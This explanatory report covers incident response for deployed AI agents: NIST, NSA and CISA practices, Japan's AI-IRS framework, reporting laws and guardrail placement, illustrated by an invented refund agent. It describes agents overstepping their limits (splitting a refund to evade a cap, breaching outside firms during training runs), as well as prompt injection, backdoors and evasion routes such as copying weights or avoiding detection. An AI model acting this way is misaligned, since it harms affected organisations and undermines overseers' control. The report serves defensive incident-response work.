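# Incident response for deployed AI systems: blocking, finding high-risk events, and diagnosis from traces

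## What is an incident in a deployed AI system, and how does it differ from a security breach?

Incident response is the organised work of stopping a harmful event in a computer system, repairing the damage and finding out why it happened. The discipline developed around security breaches, in which someone gets into a system or its data without permission. Organisations now give AI systems tasks such as answering customers and moving money, and these systems can do damage even when nobody has broken in. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits people set for it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

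### The parts of a deployed system and the parties around it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order or pay anyone on its own, so a company that wants it to do a job connects it to other software and data. A deployed AI system is the model together with that software and data, in use on real tasks.

In this invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An agent is an AI system that works in steps: it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action. This one has tools for looking up orders, searching the refund policy, issuing refunds and sending email. When a customer writes in, the harness (the software that feeds the model text and runs its tools) adds the message to the prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions, and passes both to the model. The model outputs a request for the order record,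 and the harness fetches the record and adds it to the model's input. The model then outputs a search query. The harness runs it against an index of the retailer's policy pages and adds the best-matching passages to the input. Engineers call this retrieved data, meaning text that comes from outside the model and that the retailer can change at any time. Finally, the model outputs a request to issue a refund. If the amount is below the $200 limit for a single refund, the money goes out and the customer gets an email.

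One day an outdated policy page enters the search index. The agent retrieves it, applies it and grants 400 refunds that it should have refused. The refunds average $120 and total $48,000. None is stopped, because each is below the $200 limit.

No component is obviously broken. The model applied the page it received, the search tool returned a page that was in the index, and the limit check did its arithmetic correctly 400 times.

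The people involved also fall into three groups. The developer built the model and probably sells access to it over the internet. The deployer, here the retailer, wrote the prompt, chose the tools and filled the index. Affected third parties in the refund case are mostly customers, some of whom may be asked to return the money. Third parties can also be organisations that never dealt with the system. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists organisations that were not training or evaluating an agent themselves but were reached by AI agents from training and evaluation runs in 2026, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

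These parties hold different evidence. The Mitiga co-founder points out that AI laboratories can see which tools their agents called, but only the organisation receiving those calls can see what they did. Cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may hold further records, and sometimes the means to fix the problem, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov's account of a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The retailer in the example can read its own payment ledger, but it may have to ask the developer whether the model changed last week.

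### The response cycle in computer security

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of NIST's guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. It defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so a flood or a power failure counts. The guide takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 federal statute. The definition covers anything that happens "without lawful authority" and endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of the system that holds it. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that the system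 works when someone needs it. The definition also covers violations, and imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures and acceptable use policies.

The work around such an incident is a cycle of five stages. Nelson and colleagues describe them using the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of what a security programme should achieve.

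| Stage | Function in Revision 3 | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who may switch off the refund tool; know which pages feed the index |
| Detect | Detect | Notice that refunds are running high and confirm that they are wrong |
| Respond | Respond | Stop further wrong refunds and work out how many went out |
| Recover | Recover | Correct the index, settle the accounts, turn the agent back on |
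| Learn | Improvement, a category inside Identify | Find out how the old page got in and change the process that let it |

The previous version, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, with the lessons coming at the end. Nelson and colleagues say they dropped this model because it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents now come often, and recovery can take weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to share what it has learned will often share it too late. In the new version, lessons from each function can inform all the others at any time.

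They also involve more people in the response. Incident handlers still verify the event, gather evidence and look for the root cause, but leadership may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service, and lawyers, press officers and outside providers all have roles. If a provider takes over some of the work, the contract should state what it may do without approval, such as shutting off a service immediately. A provider can spot problems sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all its customers. A model developer with thousands of deployers is in much the same position.

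The refund case cost the retailer $48,000, but it is probably not a cybersecurity incident under the statute. Nobody read data they should not have read, and the service stayed up. The index's integrity was arguably compromised, since it held a page that should not have been there. But if an employee authorized to edit the index added that page by mistake, the words "without lawful authority" do not fit. The agent did break a policy, but that policy covered refunds rather than security.

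### Attacks, malfunctions, and agents that exceed their task

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by NIST staff for the agency's May 2026 workshop, proposes two categories for such cases, based on the AI's role. In an attack, the AI is the object, and an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or of something connected to it. Examples include model theft, data poisoning, and prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a message or document so that the model treats it as a command. In an AI-induced incident, the AI is the subject, and its development, use or malfunction causes harm without any such compromise. This category includes misuse, such as a criminal using a model for help with a bioweapon, and malfunction, which covers invented facts, encouragement of a user's delusions, and reward hacking (getting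 a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task).

An agent that oversteps its assignment would fall under malfunction in this scheme, alongside a chatbot that gets a date wrong. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues for separating these two cases from each other and from a third, in which a person directs an AI tool to do harm. Its reasoning is that an account can have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one anyway, it has made no factual error, but it has exceeded its authority without an outsider causing it to.

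The refund losses could have several causes. If a fraudster slipped the old page into the index, the retailer was attacked. If a routine rebuild of the website put the page back, the system malfunctioned, and if customers heard how lenient the agent had become and sent in false claims, there was also misuse. If the index was correct but the agent split a $350 refund into two payments of $175 to get under the limit, the agent acted outside its instructions. In the accounts, all of these look the same, as refunds that should not have been paid. They may still need different investigations, as the Eurasia Review piece says. After an attack, someone has to look for anything else the fraudster changed. After a bad rebuild, someone has to check the publishing process. If the agent split payments to avoid a limit, the retailer may need the developer's help to find out why.

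### The "control incident" and the dispute over prompt injection

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies adopted "SI control incident" as the formal name for a case in which an agent oversteps. The term appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "SI" stands for "super intelligence" but means AI, whatever the system's level of capability. Under a recent executive order, federal agencies must use the new term in place of "AI" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies define an "SI agent" as typically consisting of at least one generative model and software that gives it tools for a range of discretionary actions,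 which would include the retailer's refund agent.

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. A control near-miss, according to National Law Review's summary, is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The 2014 statute, by contrast, counts imminent jeopardy as an incident. The OECD, which collects AI incident reports from the news, is closer to the agencies because it separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could.

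Control incidents need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples, as listed by National Law Review, include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission and carrying out unauthorised financial transactions. The $350 refund in two halves would be a small control incident. The 400 refunds probably would not be one, even though they should not have been paid, because the agent was following its instructions and the data it retrieved. The agencies' practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

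The objections are to the word "uninstructed." If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent carries it out, the agencies treat the action as instructed and exclude it from the definition. They do the same with a model that somebody has intentionally backdoored, or trained to misbehave on a hidden signal. National Law Review traces the exclusion to a contrast with the statute, under which a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. A control incident instead originates in the AI system, and what matters is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. On that reading, the exclusion is reasonable. Prompt injection is an attack, Raunak and Cihon classify it as one, and responders have had guidance on attacks for two decades. Counting hijacked agents together with agents that overstepped unprompted would also make it hard to tell how often agents overstep.

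According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a specialist at the identity security company BeyondTrust finds this distinction hard to apply because the agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens. The Lebanon24 piece summarises, in Arabic, an article in which he made the point, which BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. The investigator does have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so the first thing to ask is whose credentials the agent used.

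BeyondTrust has an interest in people asking that first, but its argument seems right for the opening hours of a response. On the first morning, the retailer knows that refunds are high and which account issued them. It will take longer to establish whether the old page got into the index by accident or by somebody's design, and the urgent steps are the same either way. The argument is weaker as a case against having the definition, because a label can wait until the evidence is in. Waiting becomes a problem when somebody needs the label on day one. National Law Review expects the new terms to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A deployer whose contract promises notice of "control incidents" could end up arguing about the cause before it has the facts. Mixed cases will also be awkward. If a planted command asks for one refund and the agent issues ten, nobody requested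 the other nine.

The Mitiga co-founder makes a different complaint in TechRadar, that an agent that gets into an organisation's systems is an intruder to that organisation, whoever or whatever directed it, so a definition built around the laboratory's question is of little use to the victim. The co-founder therefore advises reporting the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The October definition allows this, since one event can be a control incident for the operator and an intrusion for the victim.

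### Where the older cycle fits badly

At the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, NIST considered whether a response cycle built for security breaches can handle AI incidents at all. NIST published the findings on 2 November 2026 as Internal Report 8621, which its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes as a record of stakeholder perspectives. The report collects practitioners' judgements, and nobody has measured how often the older cycle fails. Life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", according to a passage of the report quoted by the government-technology outlet MeriTalk.

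One reason is that there may be no attacker. Much of the older vocabulary assumes there is one. "Eradication", a phase name in the 2012 cycle, makes sense when there is malware to delete or an intruder to lock out. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, classed data poisoning and backdoors as intentional AI failures, and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system works on), unauthorised decisions and user error as unintentional ones. The retailer's loss was unintentional, at least in the version where a website rebuild caused it. Detection is also harder, because security tools look for strange network traffic, infected machines and stolen logins. ExecutiveGov reports the workshop's finding that such tools may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. In the refund case, the agent used its own account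 and tools to pay amounts within its permissions.

Another reason is that the same request can produce different results. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks at random according to those probabilities. Orders and policy pages also change between runs. Workshop participants saw this as an obstacle to forensic work, because an incident may not happen again when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Suppose that the agent, given the outdated page, grants a wrong refund in 30 per cent of runs. The probability that five reruns all produce no error is then 0.7⁵, or about one in six, and an engineer who stopped there would conclude that the page was not the cause. One faithful reproduction is often enough to diagnose a fault in conventional software, but here the investigator has to estimate a rate, and needs to know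 exactly what the model received at the time.

A secure system can still do harm. MeriTalk's account of the report lists incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions and unintended actions as ways this happens. If a team checks the statute's criteria of confidentiality, integrity and availability, finds no problem and closes the case, the refunds will continue. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

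The cycle is still useful, because the retailer still has to prepare, detect, respond, recover and learn. Nelson and colleagues also already recommend that decisions during an incident take account of other risks to the organisation, including AI risks. But the stages lack specific content for this kind of incident. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that even for outright attacks, each of the four older phases needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent.

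NIST has responded by planning another revision of SP 800-61. The current guide covers cybersecurity incidents, according to Nelson (2026) in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Part A of the plan would keep that scope and address cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. Part B would address misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, such as 400 refunds from a stale policy page. MeriTalk reports that NIST is so far treating Part B only as a possibility and has set no deadline for either part.

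## What must be ready before an incident, and what must be reported after it?

When refunds are unusually high at the retailer, someone has to know which accounts the agent uses, who may switch it off, and whom to call at the model developer. These answers don't depend on what went wrong, so the retailer can settle them months earlier. Each wrong refund costs $120 on average, so working out the answers during the incident is expensive.

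### Knowing what is running and who may stop it

The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar advises companies to list every agent they run, with its owner, access and underlying model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted records to also cover data sources, infrastructure, identities and outside suppliers. For the refund agent, an entry would name the model version, the search index and the team that rebuilds it, the payment and email accounts, the $200 limit and the manager responsible. An employee who notices odd refunds can use that entry to call the web team within minutes, when they may otherwise not learn for days that the agent reads web pages.

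The inventory should also show which permissions belong to the agent alone. If the agent shares a payment login with the human support staff, revoking it stops refunds for everybody, so a manager will hesitate to revoke it. The Mitiga co-founder recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential that the company can revoke.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, a commentary on security drills in general, gives the example of a team that detects an intruder using stolen credentials but cannot respond. The analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account, the manager of the affected service first wants to know what will stop working, and the notice sent to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs.

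The remedy is to name a person and a deputy for each system, and to write down what they may do without asking anyone. The right person depends on how much harm stopping the system would cause. A night supervisor could safely be allowed to pause refunds, because customers can wait until morning. If the agent dispatched ambulances, the person allowed to pause it would first need a working way to dispatch them manually.

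### Severity levels, triggers and outside reports

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks organisations to set indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance. It names two factors, the actions the agent took without instruction and the effect on internal or external systems, but does not supply a scale. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each organisation has to write its own scale.

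The retailer might use three severity levels, each tying a trigger (a condition people can check) to an action and a person. A report of a single wrong refund goes to the support manager the next day. If a day's refunds exceed the normal total by $2,000, the supervisor on duty pauses the refund tool and investigates. If the agent acts outside its permissions or sends customer data to a stranger, the supervisor stops the whole agent and wakes the head of security.

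Suppose the agent would issue all 400 wrong refunds in one day if nobody stopped it. The 17th takes the excess past $2,000, and a prompt pause saves nearly $46,000. But if the agent issues ten a day, the daily excess is only $1,200, and the retailer can lose the full $48,000 over 40 days without reaching the trigger. A weekly threshold would catch that case, but any threshold reflects a guess about how the failure will unfold.

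People outside the team may notice what the thresholds miss, so the three agencies ask for an inbound channel through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information. This matters most when an agent has reached an outsider's systems, because that person may see the damage first and not know whom to tell. Employees also need a way to report incidents. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides for NIST's workshop, proposes a reporting channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures in detail without fear of reprisal. It also proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight, where investigators could check first-hand reports.

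### Drills

A drill tests whether these arrangements work together. A tabletop exercise is a cheap kind of drill in which people talk through an invented emergency. In-Q-Tel offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise like this can reveal that two managers each believed the other controlled the off switch. Somebody also has to press the switch on a test copy of the system to check that it works.

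The FedScoop piece argues that partners should agree before an exercise on what counts as success, because one team may count an alert as a pass while another expects investigation and containment. During the exercise, somebody records how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the adversary, how containment affected the service, and whether partners received evidence they could use. A named person is then responsible for correcting each delay. The retailer could rehearse the stale-page incident by planting an outdated policy in a test index and timing how long someone takes to pause the tool.

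### What vendors must promise in advance

The retailer does not hold all the evidence, and its suppliers may have no duty to share theirs. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants were concerned that procurement channels can limit access to information during an incident. A company that buys a model through a reseller may have no contract with the developer. Participants called for contracts to cover incident notification, audit rights, evidence and lines of communication.

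In the refund case, useful contract terms would require the developer to say when it changed the model, to preserve its records of the retailer's requests once asked, and to hand them over within a fixed number of days. The contract should also name a contact who answers at night. National Law Review also lists clauses to review on cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (promises to cover another party's losses).

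Notification can come very late when there is no set deadline. The Mitiga co-founder gives three examples from AI laboratories' disclosures about agents in training and evaluation. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. He notes that many organisations delete their audit logs after 90 days. If such an organisation is notified 84 days after a breach, it has six days to save its first records of the breach. After four months, those records are already gone.

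Keeping everything for longer can put privacy at risk, because prompts, outputs and tool records may contain customers' addresses or medical details. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving such records and protecting their contents. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these two aims with their litigation holds (orders to keep documents that a court may want) before an incident. It also notes that the agencies' practices do not address legal privilege, which can allow a company to withhold communications with its lawyers from an opponent. Companies may therefore want counsel to direct an investigation from the start, though that could make it harder to share the findings with the people harmed.

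### The ten practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

The agencies arrange their ten voluntary practices in five stages, with the instruction to consult them throughout an incident rather than in strict sequence.

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation, starting with technical controls in Practice 1. Operators give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits in its instructions, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. They discard each computing environment after one use and restrict communication between agents so that agents cannot coordinate unobserved. They also look for ways an agent could keep running after a shutdown, above all by copying the model's weights (its learned numbers) or running the model where nobody monitors it. The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit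 mistakes in the setup. Operators should therefore attack their own controls before relying on them, but use AI attackers only where exceeding their limits could not harm critical systems.

Practice 1 also calls for a control policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, software to enforce those responses, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. Practice 2 covers people, and includes independent auditors and the severity scores, drills and inbound reports described above. According to The Vanguard USA, senior leaders should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if they are satisfied with the risk.

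For detection, operators should define each agent's boundary under Practice 3 and then watch the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. They can plant canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would touch. If anyone uses the password, an agent has probably left its boundary. Practice 4 covers the monitors themselves and, according to National Law Review's summary, includes keeping agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and treating a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. The output is a risk because the monitor is often another language model, which could follow a command hidden in the text.

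In the response stage, Practice 5 has operators preserve model weights, environments and logs to the extent an investigation requires, including records of actions that a control refused. Humans verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the one under investigation. Under Practice 6, operators stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials that the agents reached. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, so they may have to stop a system even when nobody has seen it misbehave.

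Practice 7 covers recovery. Operators rebuild from versions they have verified, test the controls, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They record the decision to restart and the risk they accept with it. If the incident happened during training, recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For instance, a laboratory that penalised a model only when a monitor caught it misbehaving could accidentally train the model to avoid detection.

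Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. They ask operators to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the responders there. After meeting their legal duties to report, operators are asked to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA. National Law Review says these reports should focus on what the agent did without authorization and why, since a report about a compromised server would not normally explain that. The last practice asks operators to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

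### Deployers and victims

Much of this assumes that the reader controls the model. The retailer has no weights to preserve and cannot pause similar agents at other companies. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, emphasised unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards.

The Mitiga co-founder objects that this leaves out most of the people affected. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and he estimates the true number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the outside organisations he lists belonged to the document's main audience. He also contrasts the handful of laboratories with the tens of thousands of companies that use their models.

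He says the monitoring layers in Practice 3 leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent works. The logs of an identity or payment service are valuable because the agent does not write them. He also says Practice 6 has a laboratory revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim must find and cancel any that an agent obtained on the victim's side. He wants deployers to monitor agents from the receiving system, keep those logs longer and publish their own near-misses.

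Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder stands to gain from this conclusion, but the point about identity is sound. The refund agent's network traffic would look normal, while the payment provider's log would show which account paid whom and when. Participants in NIST's workshop also asked for better governance of the accounts and permissions that agents use.

Practices 2 and 8 require operators to listen to victims, notify them and give them evidence, so it is too strong to say that the agencies ignored victims. But the agencies give victims no instructions of their own. Deployers have somewhat more guidance, because CISA (2026) had already released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A company that runs no agents but finds one in its systems still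 has to rely on ordinary incident response and on a laboratory choosing to contact it.

### Japan's two criteria

Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is meant for executives, security teams and administrators in organisations that use AI, including small firms where one person does several of these jobs. It came out in January, nine months before the American practices. AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System, but it is a conceptual framework, not software.

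The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable and asks how well an organisation can limit the damage. It judges this by observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can follow, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and the data passing through it. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires, preferably by acting on one part of the system. The institute links observability to the detection and analysis phase of incident response, and controllability to containment and recovery. It attributes those phases to Revision 3 of NIST's guide, although Revision 3 dropped the four-phase cycle.

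The two criteria give four situations, which the refund agent can illustrate.

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | Staff see that one old page causes the refunds, and remove that page | Staff see the cause, but the index belongs to a supplier that is closed for the weekend |
| **People cannot observe it** | Staff see only high refunds, and switch off refunds for everybody | Staff can neither explain the refunds nor stop them |

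The institute calls the top-left case ideal and the bottom-right the most dangerous. The bottom-left case is easy to overlook because the loss stops. But people who cannot tell which part has failed tend to shut down too much, which the institute calls excessive countermeasures. For example, a retailer that refuses all refunds for a week may annoy more customers than the stale page did.

Like the Japanese institute, NIST, NSA and CISA ask for monitoring and rapid blocking. Of the four, only the institute asks an organisation to rate each system on both before trusting it with a task, and only the institute treats an unnecessarily wide shutdown as a failure of preparation. It also expects an organisation to be able to explain its actions afterwards, which means recording the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions.

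Its definition of an AI incident is also wider, covering behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that society or the organisation will tolerate. The 400 refunds could meet this definition, but they probably fall outside the American definition of a control incident. The institute adds that people may not recognise such an event as an AI incident at first, and may handle it as a security incident. A response plan should therefore let staff start responding before they know what kind of incident it is.

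The American list is easier to act on. The Japan AI Safety Institute says in its summary of the framework that it is not offering a list of best practices. It also explores using an AI "incident judge" to infer causes and decide how far the damage extends. This could help when events move faster than people can respond, but the organisation would also have to observe and control the judge and add it to its inventory.

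### The legal duties in December 2026

The practices and AI-IRS are voluntary. The European Union and California have binding requirements to report AI incidents, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. These requirements mainly cover companies that build AI systems and models, and most apply only after severe harm.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or for judging creditworthiness. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and always within a maximum number of days. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system that identifies a serious incident must immediately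 inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 73 is in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but a provider probably has nothing to report under it in December 2026 because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed those and other rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts.

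Since August 2025, Article 55 has also required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The law presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is a voluntary way to show compliance, sets reporting deadlines in days.

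California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both use the term "critical safety incident". In California it has four forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
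- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before 2 December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The article has no list of fields; the provider may send an incomplete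 report first |
| EU code of practice (voluntary; the duty behind it binds since August 2025) | Developer that signed the code, to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, response and root cause, with updates as the inquiry proceeds |
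| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use of the model |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developer of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description |

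Article 73 also bars a provider, before it informs the authorities, from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The wording concerns investigation, so it does not seem to forbid an emergency stop. It would affect an engineer who wants to retrain a model or rebuild an index to see whether the fault goes away. The safe course is to copy the system as it stood, inform the authorities, and then experiment on the copy.

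These triggers miss many of the events that the American agencies call control incidents. An agent that strays from a test and breaks into another company's server may cause no bodily injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. Under California's law, the developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth definition describes. The code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits such a case better. A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but it is not law.

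None of the four rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent. The reports go to public authorities. These laws support the Mitiga co-founder's complaint better than the October practices do, because the practices at least ask for notification. A victim may still have a right to notice under a contract or another law. If an agent exposes personal data, for example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify its regulator, and requires it to tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

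### Does the retailer have to report the refunds?

If the retailer sells in the EU, California and New York, none of the four rules requires a report of the 400 wrong refunds its agent has just granted.

Handling refunds for shop customers is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so Article 73 would not apply even after December 2027. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name may well be the provider, so the retailer falls outside the article because of how it uses the agent, not because another company developed the model. The code of practice binds only model developers that signed it, and this developer would have little to report, since the model applied the page it received and the loss was $48,000 of the retailer's own money. California and New York also place the duty on the developer. Nobody was hurt, nobody accessed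 the model's weights, and the loss is about one twenty-thousandth of California's $1 billion threshold.

The answer is the same if the agent splits a $350 refund into smaller ones to stay under the $200 limit. This is a small control incident, which the retailer could voluntarily report to NIST and NSA. It is not a critical safety incident, because evading a retailer's payment limit does not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

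The result would be different if the retailer used an agent to decide which customers may buy on credit. That system would be high-risk, and if it turned people down because of their ethnic origin, the refusals could breach EU duties that protect fundamental rights. From 2 December 2027, the provider would have to report such a breach within 15 days. If the retailer had bought the agent from a supplier, it would have to inform the supplier immediately.

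The remaining obligations for the refunds come from contracts. The retailer's insurer or payment provider may require prompt notice of a loss. The developer must share its records with the retailer only if their agreement requires it. National Law Review also expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. An insurer disputing the $48,000 might therefore ask who had the authority to pause the refund tool and why that person did not do so.

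## How does a policy block a harmful output or action while the system is running?

The retailer's $200 limit is a guardrail, a check outside the model that can allow, change, hold or refuse an input, output or action. A guardrail applies a policy, which is a written rule for when to do each of these. The limit worked as written but still let $48,000 through. To do better, an engineer has to decide where in the agent's work to put a check and how the check should decide.

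### Following one request

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her headphones arrived cracked and asks for her $120 back. NVIDIA's software library NeMo Guardrails can check her request at several points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls these checks rails.

An input rail receives her message before the model does. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the rail can pass the message on, alter it (for example, by masking a card number), or reject it and stop all further processing. At this point the rail can check only what the customer wrote, which in the refund case was ordinary.

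The harness then fetches passages from the retailer's policy pages, and a retrieval rail can drop a passage before it reaches the model. This rail could have removed the outdated page if the page carried a date or status that software could read. Deployers can easily leave out this check. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets them check only the user's input and skip search results and earlier conversation. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that its filter, Model Armor, does not screen uploaded files such as PDFs when connected in this way. The filter would therefore not examine an attached receipt that contained a planted command.

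Next, the model proposes a tool call to refund order 5512 by $120. A check at this point, before the money moves, receives the tool's name, the order number, the amount and the account in use. It can allow the call, lower the amount, hold the call until a person approves it, or refuse. It can also return a reason with the refusal so that the model can propose something else. Without some limit on retries, an agent could keep rewording a bad call until one version passed. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ends the whole session when the retries run out.

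An execution rail can also check the result that the tool returns. An order record may contain text that a stranger wrote, such as a delivery note, and the rail can remove that text before the model reads the record. But the rail cannot undo what the tool did. If the tool has just paid a refund, hiding the confirmation might lead the model to pay it again.

Finally, the agent writes an email to the customer. An output rail can mask an address in the email, replace the text or withhold it. This works best when the software can wait for the complete text. In a chat window, the reply often appears piece by piece. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that its service keeps sending pieces until the filter detects something harmful, so the customer may already have read the beginning.

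NVIDIA's library also has dialog rails, which steer a conversation over several turns. For the refund agent, though, the tool call matters most, because the email only reports a refund that has already happened.

### Fixed rules

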